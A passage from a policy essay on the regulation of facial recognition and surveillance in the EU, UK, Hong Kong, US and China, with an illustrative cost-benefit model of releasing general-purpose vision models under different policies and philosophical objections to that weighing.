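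Italy's rules took effect on 30 September 2026 and allow real-time identification with a judicial authority's approval, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The government had amended its decree after a warning from the EU and a dispute within the governing coalition, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). Both a prosecutor and a judge check each request. The decree also forbids permanent biometric archives and requires police to delete images after seven days, il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, adds that the privacy regulator gained a stronger role. The EU's ban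 didn't keep live recognition out of Italy, but EU pressure seems to have tightened the rules before police started using it.

*Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (Gräsberg, 2026) reports that Swedish police planned to start using real-time facial recognition in Malmö in autumn 2026 and hoped to catch more contract killers. The Swedish Bar Association had objected to a proposal to let prosecutors approve the searches without a public representative to argue for the people affected. Its objection has some support in EU case law. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a prosecutor who directs an investigation isn't independent enough to approve access to a suspect's phone records. The court might apply the same reasoning to facial recognition searches.

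The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded images, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. Most of the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. Makers will have to manage bias in their data and build in automatic logging. Police will generally need approval for a search within 48 hours, but not when they are first identifying a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. That is one of the most common reasons to search a recording, so the exemption could cover many police searches. Sweden is already preparing for searches of recorded images, and in December 2025 it consulted on their use by police and customs (Regeringskansliet, *Remiss av promemorian Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering*, 2025).

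#### The United Kingdom

British police currently rely on several general laws on policing, data protection, equality and human rights. On 4 November 2026, the government announced that it would replace this arrangement with a specific framework, set out in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The framework would cover police and some other public bodies in England and Wales, and the government plans to include it in a Police Reform Bill.

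The law would require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so officers would need to believe that wanted people could be in the area. It would also require rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would check compliance and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police would follow a statutory code of practice, and businesses such as shops would have a separate one.

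None of this was law by mid-November, and the government hadn't yet put the bill before Parliament. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics and public cameras. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan but asked how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a particular technology works, and how anyone will enforce the code for businesses. He also asked whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise.

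An injunction is a strong power, but it is slow if the watchdog first has to discover a breach, negotiate with the force and go to court. A rule that no force may start using a system until it has passed an independent test would apply earlier, much as the FDA reviews a medical device before it is sold.

The Home Office has competing roles because it pays for camera vans, commissions tests and writes the rules. It describes a new algorithm for searching recorded images as "highly accurate and without bias". It should publish the error rates for each group and the size of the test.

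A government survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales is a better guide to how much surveillance the public wants than the consultation. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the consultation drew 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, which the government doesn't treat as representative.

#### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's police run SmartView, a network of more than 10,000 cameras that they plan to expand to about 60,000 by 2028, according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026). They switched on face recognition in November 2026. Officers can search recordings for a suspect or ask for an alert when someone next appears on camera. The network's AI also monitors crowds and reads licence plates, as CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026)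 reports.

During a trial in October, police found a care-home resident in their eighties within an hour and a half of the missing-person report, according to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local news. Police also credit SmartView with helping them make 2,831 arrests by the end of October. Those arrests came before the full launch of face recognition, so they mostly show the value of ordinary cameras.

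An officer of at least inspector rank has to approve each search. *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports that police told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that only a small number of trained officers have access and that the force logs and reviews every operation. These controls should help prevent an officer from looking up a former partner, but they offer less protection against a search that the force itself wants, such as one for the organisers of a protest, because the approving officer works for the same force. The permitted purposes include national security, which is broad enough to cover some political activity.

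Police can keep recognition data for up to 180 days, as The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026) also reports. News reports disagree on whether this data includes pictures of faces or only times and places. The digest's Chinese edition notes that, as of 8 November, nobody had explained whether the data covers everyone who passes a camera or only the people police search for. Data on everyone would give police a six-month record of where people went, while data on search targets alone would be closer to an ordinary case file.

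Police also plan to connect the cameras of several shopping malls. They say the Privacy Commissioner sees no legal problem, but the digest found no public statement from the commissioner by 8 November. The commissioner's general 2025 guidance says tracking people by their faces needs strong justification. Malls can decide whether to put up signs about the connection.

For now, limited computing power keeps police from running face recognition on every camera. This protection won't last long, because the cost of running AI models is falling quickly. If Hong Kong wants a lasting limit on the number of cameras, it needs to put one in law.

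#### The United States

No general federal law governs police use of face recognition. In September 2026, members of Congress revived a bill that would require Congress to explicitly authorise federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). At present, federal agencies can often adopt such systems unless a law forbids it.

Some states regulate private companies much more strictly than police. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent breach and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. To settle one such lawsuit in 2022, Clearview AI, which built a face database from billions of web pictures, agreed to stop selling access to most private companies in the US. It also agreed to stop serving police in Illinois for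 five years, although the state's law exempts government agencies. Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024.

Towns can also stop paying for surveillance systems. At least ten local governments moved to restrict or drop Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras between the summer and early November 2026, according to TechCrunch. Voters in League City, Texas, rejected the cameras, and New Bedford, Massachusetts, decided not to renew its contract. The council in Milford, Connecticut, instead decided that it must approve any expansion of surveillance.

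Ending a contract may not end the surveillance immediately. In Excelsior Springs, Missouri, the cameras kept collecting drivers' data even after someone covered them with bags. A town should require the vendor to switch off the cameras, delete the data and prove that it has done both.

#### China

China's internet regulator and Ministry of Public Security jointly wrote the country's rules on face recognition, which took effect on 1 June 2025. An organisation must have a specific purpose to use face recognition and must choose the method that affects people least. It can't make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose. It also can't install the technology in private areas such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets. Once it stores the faces of 100,000 people, it has 30 working days to register with the authorities.

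These limits give people real protection against a landlord or a gym, but much less against the state. Organisations can install face recognition in public places if it is necessary for public security and they put up signs. Police don't need approval from an independent court to run a search. The rules also exempt processing faces to develop face recognition or train algorithms. A Chinese company can therefore train an encoder on faces without following these rules, although the country's general privacy law still applies.

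### Controls on exports

Export controls can keep a company from supplying surveillance technology to a government that would use it for repression. In October 2019, the US restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations that it linked to repression in Xinjiang, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. American suppliers now need a licence to sell them most controlled goods and technology.

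Export controls work better for chips than for encoders. US export rules generally don't apply to software that its developer has already made public, so a restricted company could probably download DINOv2 legally, even though it couldn't freely buy the hardware to train a similar model. Chinese companies also make good face recognition systems, so blocking American ones may add little protection for people in China. Blocking them could matter more in countries that don't make such systems, unless those countries buy from China.

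Since 2021, the EU has required exporters of cyber-surveillance technology to look for human rights risks. An exporter that learns its product may be used for repression has to tell the authorities, who decide whether the export needs a licence. But the rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, face recognition for analysing stored video could qualify, but not automatically. A vendor could argue that visible street cameras aren't covert and that a general-purpose encoder isn't specially designed for surveillance.

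### Whether the rules work

Known breaches show how these rules fail, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often police break them. Most known breaches came to light through journalists, lawsuits or complaints, and a force that hides its searches well will look compliant.

San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and Austin, Texas, followed in 2020. In 2024, the Washington Post reported that officers in both cities had asked other police forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police had done so at least five times, without getting a match. These requests went against the purpose of the ban, but five known requests in about five years suggest that it greatly reduced use. A better ban would forbid police to ask anyone else for face recognition results or accept them.

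New Orleans had a weaker rule, which allowed face recognition only in searches for particular suspects in violent crimes and required police to report their use of it. According to a 2025 Washington Post investigation, a private non-profit organisation ran more than 200 cameras with live face recognition and sent alerts to officers' phones. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, most of which police left out of their reports to the city council. The police chief stopped the automatic alerts after reporters began asking questions.

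Austrian police used face matching from 2020 until at least 2023 on a legal basis that the regulator has now rejected. Politicians had questioned that basis from the start, but the interior ministry ignored their doubts. epicenter.works argues that every search under the same law was unlawful. Before the ruling, one Austrian spent two months in prison after software wrongly identified him as the leader of a criminal organisation.

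Fines don't always work. Privacy regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintains that European law doesn't apply to it, and regulators have struggled to collect the money. Fines work better against companies with shops or staff in the country. The Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona paid about €2.5 million in 2021 for using face recognition to spot people whom courts had banned from its stores, and it had already stopped using the system.

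#### Exceptions and substitutes

A narrow exception for police use of face recognition can widen if the government decides what counts as a crime. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed a ban on Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended a banned event. The AI Act doesn't list attending a march among its serious crimes, but its ban covers only real-time identification, so the government could argue that identifying marchers later from photographs was legal. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and police later said they wouldn't penalise those who attended, though the threat of identification may have kept others at home.

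The AI Act also doesn't apply to systems used only for national security. Outsiders can't easily check this exclusion, because a government can keep both the use and its reasons secret. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency is monitoring the risks of live recognition. The agency will need figures from national police to tell whether the exceptions remain rare.

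Police can also switch to software that a ban doesn't mention. In 2025, MIT Technology Review described Track, a tool from the American company Veritone that follows people through video by their body size, hair, clothes and accessories. It doesn't use faces, so many local bans on face recognition don't cover it. General-purpose encoders make such tools easier to build. To prevent such switching, a legislature should regulate the tracking of individuals by any feature, with clear exceptions for harmless uses such as counting visitors.

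Such a law would also need to cover private operators. The EU's ban applies only to police and those who act for them. A shop that scans its customers has to comply with data protection law, and its system will also be subject to the rules for high-risk systems from December 2027. Britain's planned code for businesses could help close this gap, but only if it also controls what shops may pass to police.

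### When health and policing share data

Function creep occurs when a system or its data is approved for one purpose and then used for others. Police have used health data even where people had good reason to think it was only for their care. In 2003, Swedish police investigating the murder of the foreign minister Anna Lindh obtained a suspect's blood sample from a collection taken from newborns to test for disease. The sample helped to identify the killer, but its use also showed Swedish families that medical samples could become police evidence.

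Singapore's government said it would use data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 app, only for contact tracing. In January 2021, it admitted that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime. This limit was better than none, but it came only after people had trusted the government's promise and installed the app.

Medical images can be reused in a similar way, because software can tell when two chest X-rays or brain scans come from the same patient. This could identify a body or reveal whose scans are in a supposedly anonymous research collection, though it would rarely help police find a person in the street.

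Some laws don't yet account for the use of medical scans to identify people. The Illinois law excludes X-rays, CT, MRI and mammograms taken for medical purposes from its definition of biometric identifiers. This made sense in 2008, when the exclusion's main effect was to spare hospitals from asking for extra consent. Now it might let a company identify people from their scans without breaching the law. A better exclusion would cover only the use of scans for care and research, not for identifying someone.

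US federal health privacy rules let a hospital give police a short list of facts to help find a suspect, including the person's name, type of injury and visible features. Scans aren't on the list, and the rules don't let hospitals share DNA or dental records this way. To get more, police generally need a court order, a warrant or another legal basis.

Hospital cameras need protection as well. A picture of someone outside a cancer or abortion clinic may reveal far more about their health than a picture of them in a shopping mall. If police could search a hospital's cameras from their offices, as Hong Kong's police can with connected malls, some patients might stay away. A law could keep hospitals out of police camera networks and require police to get a court order for recordings, with an exception for emergencies such as an attack in the building.

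Police surveillance can also creep into public health. In March 2020, Moscow's police said that the city's cameras and face recognition had caught about 200 people breaking quarantine. The city already had the cameras, so it could repurpose them within weeks. This arguably protected people during an epidemic, but emergency powers could last, or officials could use a health system to control people for other reasons. In 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou gave red Covid codes, which restricted travel, to more than 1,300 bank customers. Many of them had been trying to recover frozen savings or to protest, and they posed no known health risk. The city punished five officials after a public outcry.

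When a government links health and police systems in an emergency, an expiry date would limit the later use of the link and the shared data for other purposes. The law should require the government to delete the data and cut the link on a fixed day unless the legislature votes to renew the arrangement. Developers can help by storing medical embeddings without names and keeping the key that links them to patients at the hospital, although someone with a matching scan could still identify the patient.

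### Banning or regulating live recognition

Civil liberties groups call live facial recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", as TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports. Their argument for a ban applies even if the software makes no mistakes, because once a city has the cameras, watchlists and connections between them, a later government can use them against protesters or migrants just by changing a rule. A ban is also easier to enforce than a test of proportionality, because an inspector only has to find out whether live recognition is running, rather than judge thousands of decisions about where to use it and whom to put on a watchlist.

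The best argument against a ban is that it also harms people, although they are harder to identify. Police used the cameras in London to arrest a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years, and in Hong Kong to quickly find a vulnerable missing person. Without the cameras, some wanted people would stay free and some missing people would come to harm. A ban also gives only limited protection against a future government, since a parliament that can loosen a rule can usually repeal a ban. Repeal would be public, though, and the government would still need time to install a system.

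Supporters of regulated use add that police already identify people from photographs and descriptions, often with no record of their mistakes. A law can make face recognition easier to check than these older methods. For example, anyone can use the Met's log to compare alerts, errors and arrests.

Opponents can reply that London's log contains only what one force chose to publish, and that Austria and New Orleans show what can happen when nobody outside the force is checking. Supporters can partly answer this objection by making permission temporary. If a force had to publish its results and pass an outside audit every year to continue, poor oversight would end the deployment.

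The choice between a ban and limited use should therefore depend partly on who can check the police. There is a reasonable case for narrow, temporary use against serious crime where courts are independent and a regulator can inspect the logs and stop a police force from using the system. A ban is safer where police approve their own searches and outsiders can't see the records. But a government that avoids outside checks is also less likely to pass a ban or obey one.

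## Working out the net effect under different policies

Judging the overall effect of releasing a general-purpose vision model means comparing cancers found earlier with wanted people arrested, innocent people stopped and protesters who stay at home. These outcomes have no common unit, but a simple calculation can still show which assumptions a decision depends on and how much a different policy would change the answer.

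### A model with three inputs

For each use, the calculation needs three numbers:

- m, the share of deployments that would not exist without the general-purpose model
- a, the number of deployments under a given policy
- v, the average value of one deployment per year, meaning its benefits minus its harms

Multiplying them gives the effect of that use, and adding the uses gives the net effect:

net effect = (m × a × v for health) + (m × a × v for surveillance)

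Not releasing the model scores zero. Deployments that would exist anyway drop out, because they are there whether or not the developer releases it.

The numbers in the following example are invented, and the units are arbitrary. A deployment is one diagnostic tool at one hospital, or one surveillance system run by one organisation. The example assumes that a free encoder helps more where labelled images are scarce, so m is 0.5 for health and 0.3 for surveillance.

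| Policy | Health | Surveillance | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.5 × 80 × 0.2 = 8 | 0.3 × 40 × (−3) = −36 | −28 |
| Device approval only | 0.5 × 60 × 1 = 30 | −36 | −6 |
| Approval, plus a licence ban that removes 30% of surveillance deployments | 30 | 0.3 × 28 × (−3) = −25.2 | +4.8 |
| Approval, plus strict rules for police | 30 | 0.3 × 15 × (−0.5) = −2.25 | +27.75 |

Approval cuts the number of health deployments from 80 to 60 but raises their average value from 0.2 to 1. If it did this only by keeping bad tools out of hospitals, the 20 excluded tools would have had to average −2.2 each. More plausibly, approval also makes companies improve the tools they sell. Even if approval raises the average less than this, it still beats no rules as long as the 60 remaining tools average more than about 0.27.

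### How easily the answer changes

With approval alone, the result changes sign when v for surveillance is −2.5, since 0.3 × 40 × 2.5 = 30, or when v stays at −3 but m for surveillance is 0.25 instead of 0.3. No existing study could distinguish an m of 0.25 from 0.3, so a result of −6 or +4.8 is not reliable.

Ranges are better inputs than single numbers. Suppose m is between 0.3 and 0.6 for health and between 0.1 and 0.4 for surveillance, and the value v of each surveillance deployment is between −1 and −4. With approval alone, the net effect could be anywhere from −46 to +32. With strict police rules that keep v between −0.2 and −1, it ranges from +12 to about +36. The second policy has a positive net effect across these ranges, but only because the example assumes that the rules work.

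Averages can also mislead. Suppose half of the 40 surveillance deployments are ordinary face recognition, with an m of 0.1 and a v of −2, and the other half are gait recognition or video search, with an m of 0.5 and a v of −4. The averages are still 0.3 and −3, but the surveillance total is −44 instead of −36, because the model adds most to the worst uses. An assessor should therefore calculate the total for each kind of surveillance separately.

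The licence ban has a similar problem. Companies with careful lawyers are the most likely to obey it, and their systems may be the least harmful. If the 12 deployments that disappear averaged only −1, the remaining 28 would total −108, and the net effect would be −2.4 instead of +4.8. The ban also achieves little if the vendors who obey it switch to another encoder.

The formula leaves out the effect a general-purpose model can have on deployments that would exist without it, for example by making an existing tool more accurate. In the approval-only case, 30 health deployments and 28 surveillance deployments would exist anyway. If the model made each health deployment better by 0.1 and each surveillance deployment worse by 0.1, that would add 3 to the net effect and subtract 2.8. These changes nearly cancel, but they might not with other values.

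The scores also assume the rules apply from the first day. Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the British government did not propose legal "parameters" for the cameras until three years after trials on the town's streets. If a developer released the model with no rules in place and strict ones came three years later, the total by then would be −84, and getting back to zero at +27.75 a year would take just over three more years. If device approval already existed, the total would be −18, and recovery would take about eight months.

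### If police use does more good than harm

Many people would reject a negative v for police use. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, as saying that policing would fail if it could not "keep pace with criminals through technology". One arrest during the Croydon pilot led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender, according to SC Media.

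If each surveillance deployment is worth +1, releasing the model is better than withholding it under every policy, and the ranking of the policies changes.

| Policy | Net effect if v is −3 without police rules | Net effect if v is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | −28 | +20 |
| Device approval only | −6 | +42 |
| Approval and licence ban | +4.8 | +38.4 |
| Approval and strict police rules | +27.75 | +34.5 |

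The licence ban now lowers the net effect by 3.6 units because it removes useful deployments. Strict police rules lower it by 7.5 units if the 15 deployments they allow still average +1. They would do better than approval alone only if those 15 averaged more than +2.67, which could happen if the rules reserved the cameras for the most serious crimes.

Rules that improve each deployment without reducing the number of deployments raise the net effect by both supporters' and critics' estimates. If independent testing and logged searches left all 40 deployments in place, a supporter who thought these rules raised v from 1 to 1.5 would estimate that the net effect rose from 42 to 48. A critic who thought they raised v from −3 to −2 would estimate that it rose from −6 to +6. The two sides could therefore agree on testing and logs while still disagreeing about whether police should have the cameras.

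### What the evidence says about each input

Accuracy tests suggest that m is near zero for clear faces and tissue slides, and higher for gait, video search and organs that few medical encoders cover. But m counts deployments, and accuracy is only one reason that deployments happen. Several hospitals might install a tool because its encoder is free, even if it is slightly less accurate, while a slight gain in accuracy may not lead any extra hospitals to install one.

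The value of m also depends on the baseline. A developer choosing between open weights and a hosted service has to compare them with each other, not only with older technology. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models and found that most left out at least one step needed to establish the added risk.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk can also build up over successive releases. If ten releases each raised the number of surveillance deployments by 3%, the total would rise by 34%, so a regulator should also estimate m for all similar models released over several years combined.

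Only partial counts exist for a, because neither the FDA's device list nor London's police log shows how many systems use a general-purpose model.

The evidence on v is better for health than for surveillance. The Swedish breast screening trial suggests that v is positive for one specialised tool, but figures on police cameras seldom separate the cameras' effect from that of ordinary police work.

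The effects of the policies are uncertain too. The 30% figure for the licence ban is a guess, and police rules seem to have worked much better in San Francisco than in New Orleans.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a 10% error in any one surveillance input changes the approval-only result by the same 3.6 units. The input with the widest range therefore matters most. For surveillance that input is v, since people disagree even about whether it is positive.

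### Does policy really decide the outcome?

In the first table, the net effect of the same vision model ranges from −28 to +27.75 depending on policy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* supports the general idea, since it treats regulation and oversight as part of a model's risk and notes that changes in them can alter the risk even if the model's capabilities stay the same. But the example assumes that policy has a large effect, and there are three good reasons to doubt this.

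#### "Only the users matter"

On one view, a vision model is a neutral tool, like a hammer, which people can use to build or to injure. Pitt's *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014) gives the fullest defence of this view. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* sets out the argument in two steps: an object contains a value in a meaningful sense only if we can observe the value in it, and we never can.

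Pitt's main example is a set of plans for a bridge. Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, claimed that the New York planner Robert Moses built overpasses too low for buses to keep poor and Black people away from a public beach. Pitt replies that the plans show heights and distances, and that nobody can point to the racism in them. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, notes that historians have also disputed the story itself.

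Miller proposes that an object embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. A camera system with a watchlist and an alarm would probably pass this test, but DINOv3 would not, because the features that help it recognise a person from several angles also help it outline a tumour. This result doesn't prove that DINOv3 is neutral, since Miller doesn't present the test as the only way an object can embody a value.

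Heyndels finds Miller's reply to Pitt unconvincing but also rejects the view that artefacts are neutral. People make artefacts for a purpose, so a description that leaves out their functions is incomplete, and harmful functions count even if the designer didn't intend them. On this view, Meta can't fully describe DINOv3 by listing only the uses it hoped for.

The neutral-tool view barely weakens the claim that policy matters, whichever side is right about bridges. If only users matter, then rules for users should matter a great deal, which is a reason to prefer rules for police to licence bans. The view doesn't excuse the developer, who chooses to release the model, and whenever m is above zero, some users could not have acted without it.

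#### "Computer vision was built for watching people"

A second objection is that the field leans towards surveillance from the start, so later rules can't do much. Kalluri and colleagues found human data in 90% of the vision papers they sampled, which seems to support this. However, CSET used a narrower definition and classed less than 10% of vision papers from 2015 to 2019 as surveillance research. The most common tasks in CSET's study were general-purpose, so progress on them could improve surveillance and many other applications.

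Winner distinguishes technologies that require a particular kind of political power from those that are only strongly compatible with one. The atom bomb requires a strict chain of command. Solar panels suit local control, but a central authority could own them all. An encoder requires neither a police force nor a hospital. But a city-wide camera network seems strongly compatible with central control, because a few people in one room can watch everyone else.

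In the model, a lean towards surveillance means more surveillance deployments. Doubling the number would lower the net effect from −6 to −42 with approval alone, but only from +27.75 to +25.5 with strict police rules that still allowed the same share of deployments. A strong lean would therefore make police rules more important, provided that police obeyed them.

#### "Rules follow power"

The most serious objection is that the governments most likely to abuse the model are the least likely to restrain themselves. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local police in China bought more face recognition technology after unrest in their area. The purchases also seemed to reduce unrest, since weather that normally makes it more likely had less effect in places where police had already bought more of the technology. Face recognition bought by other parts of government made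 no such difference, which suggests that police use was the cause.

The contracts also strengthened the industry. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and was three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that face recognition is the main reason for China's political stability.

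*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, of which China accounted for 250 and the United States 215. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI than expected from their purchases of other advanced technology, and were especially likely to buy it from China in years of unrest. These purchases coincided with a decline in their political institutions. The researchers found no erosion of electoral institutions when mature democracies bought from China.

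Mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals each for the technology, compared with 8.5 for the other countries, so autocracies don't necessarily buy most of it. The data come largely from company announcements and news reports, and don't include how many cameras each deal covered.

This objection can overturn the best result in the example. Suppose 24 of the 40 surveillance deployments are in countries that adopt strict police rules and average −1, while 16 are in countries without such rules and average −6. The overall average is still −3. The rules reduce the 24 to nine, at −0.5 each, but leave the 16 alone:

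0.3 × (9 × −0.5 + 16 × −6) = −30.15

The net effect is then −0.15 instead of +27.75.

However, m may be lower in the second group, because those governments can already buy good specialised systems. If m were 0.1 there, the net effect would be +19.05. The evidence on faces supports a lower m, but the case is weaker for gait and video search, where general-purpose encoders add more.

Some rules don't depend on the buyer's government. Brookings' *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, which summarises an earlier version of the trade study, suggests regulating this trade like trade in other products that cause harm across borders. That could work for cameras and finished systems, but like existing export controls, it would do little about weights that anyone can download. Laws on policing can largely determine how a model is used at home, but for countries that don't restrain their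 police, the developer's decision whether to release the weights matters most.

### Objections to adding up at all

Some people would think the sum is the wrong way to decide even if all three inputs were estimated perfectly. The philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", which limit what we may do in pursuit of a good result. On this view, a government can't justify tracking peaceful protesters by pointing to the number of tumours the same encoder finds. Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, observe that even an almost perfectly accurate and fair system can affect privacy and freedom of assembly and expression.

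The usual reply is that governments already accept some intrusion in exchange for safety, for example when they let police stop drivers to test for alcohol. Refusing to weigh intrusion against safety doesn't avoid the choice, because a ban on cameras also leaves some missing people unfound. This argument is convincing for small intrusions with a clear purpose, but much less so for identifying people at a protest, where the harm is to their ability to oppose the government that does the weighing.

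#### Gains and losses for different people

The example's result of +4.8 combines +30 for patients with −25.2 for people under surveillance, so it does not mean a small improvement for everyone. Some people belong to both groups, but finding a stranger's cancer early does not help someone whom police repeatedly stop by mistake.

Winner's history of the mechanical tomato harvester shows how a net gain can hide losses for some people. The machine cut costs in California by about $5 to $7 a ton, and production rose. But the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody seems to have planned this, but the machines cost more than $50,000 each, so only large farms could use them.

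An assessor can report each group's result separately or give losses extra weight. If losses from surveillance count double, the net effect of approval with a licence ban falls from +4.8 to −20.4, while that of approval with strict police rules falls only from +27.75 to +25.5. Any choice of weights, including weighting everyone equally, is a moral judgement.

#### Systems that are hard to remove

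Scoring each year alike assumes that a city could switch off its cameras when the balance changed. Winner argues that societies have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and that this freedom largely disappears once they have invested money and formed habits around it.

In a second invented example, a camera network is worth +1 a year under present rules, but each year there is a 2% chance that a government starts using it for repression, after which it is worth −20 a year. Over 20 years, the expected total is about −58, compared with +20 if the abuse never starts. If someone could reliably shut the network down after one year of abuse, the expected total would be nearly +10. A repressive government is unlikely to shut it down itself, so either a court has to have the power to do so, or the network's permission has to expire before abuse begins.

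The model also treats each deployment separately. In *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) criticise recent philosophy of technology for focusing too narrowly on single objects and their immediate effects, when technologies also help determine what kind of politics is possible. One camera outside a station probably keeps nobody from joining a protest, but cameras on every route to the square might. So *v* can get worse as *a* rises, which simple multiplication does not capture.

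### Setting limits first and weighing within them

A decision-maker who accepts some of these objections can still use the model, but only after ruling some things out. The EU's AI Act does this by first limiting live identification to a short list of purposes. Under the 2021 proposal, as Negri and colleagues describe it, police then had to weigh how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the system against the consequences for people's rights.

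Any comparison of benefit and harm should include less intrusive options. Negri and colleagues list three alternatives to face recognition: doing nothing, sending officers to the site, and having people watch ordinary cameras. If officers at the entrances to a stadium could find a suspect almost as well as face recognition could, scanning 50,000 faces would add a large intrusion for little extra benefit.

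Negri and colleagues also borrow a rule from weather forecasting. Preventing a loss L at a cost C is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is greater than C divided by L. If protecting a crop costs $1,000 and frost would destroy $10,000 worth, the farmer should act when the chance of frost is above 10%. With cameras, C is partly a loss of privacy and L may be a life, so someone has to judge how they compare. Fixed limits make a mistake in that judgement less dangerous, because the worst uses remain prohibited.

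Developers can set limits too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses red lines to mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines to give early warning. It recommends more cautious triggers for open weights because the developer can't add controls later. Its red lines concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the same approach could work for vision models. For example, a developer could treat a large improvement in identifying people by gait as a yellow line that requires an outside review before release.

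If a government decides that no police force may track people without approval from outside the force, that excludes the first three policies in the example, including the licence ban, which scores +4.8. Of the two remaining options, strict police rules score higher than no release.

A developer can't pass police laws, but it can choose who gets the weights. If it gave them only to approved applicants, health deployments might fall from 60 to 40 and surveillance deployments from 40 to five. People with leaked copies would run those five surveillance deployments. At the original values of 1 and −3, the net effect would be 20 − 4.5 = +15.5, which is better than the licence ban but worse than open release under police rules that work everywhere. Twenty hospitals would also go without a tool they could have used.
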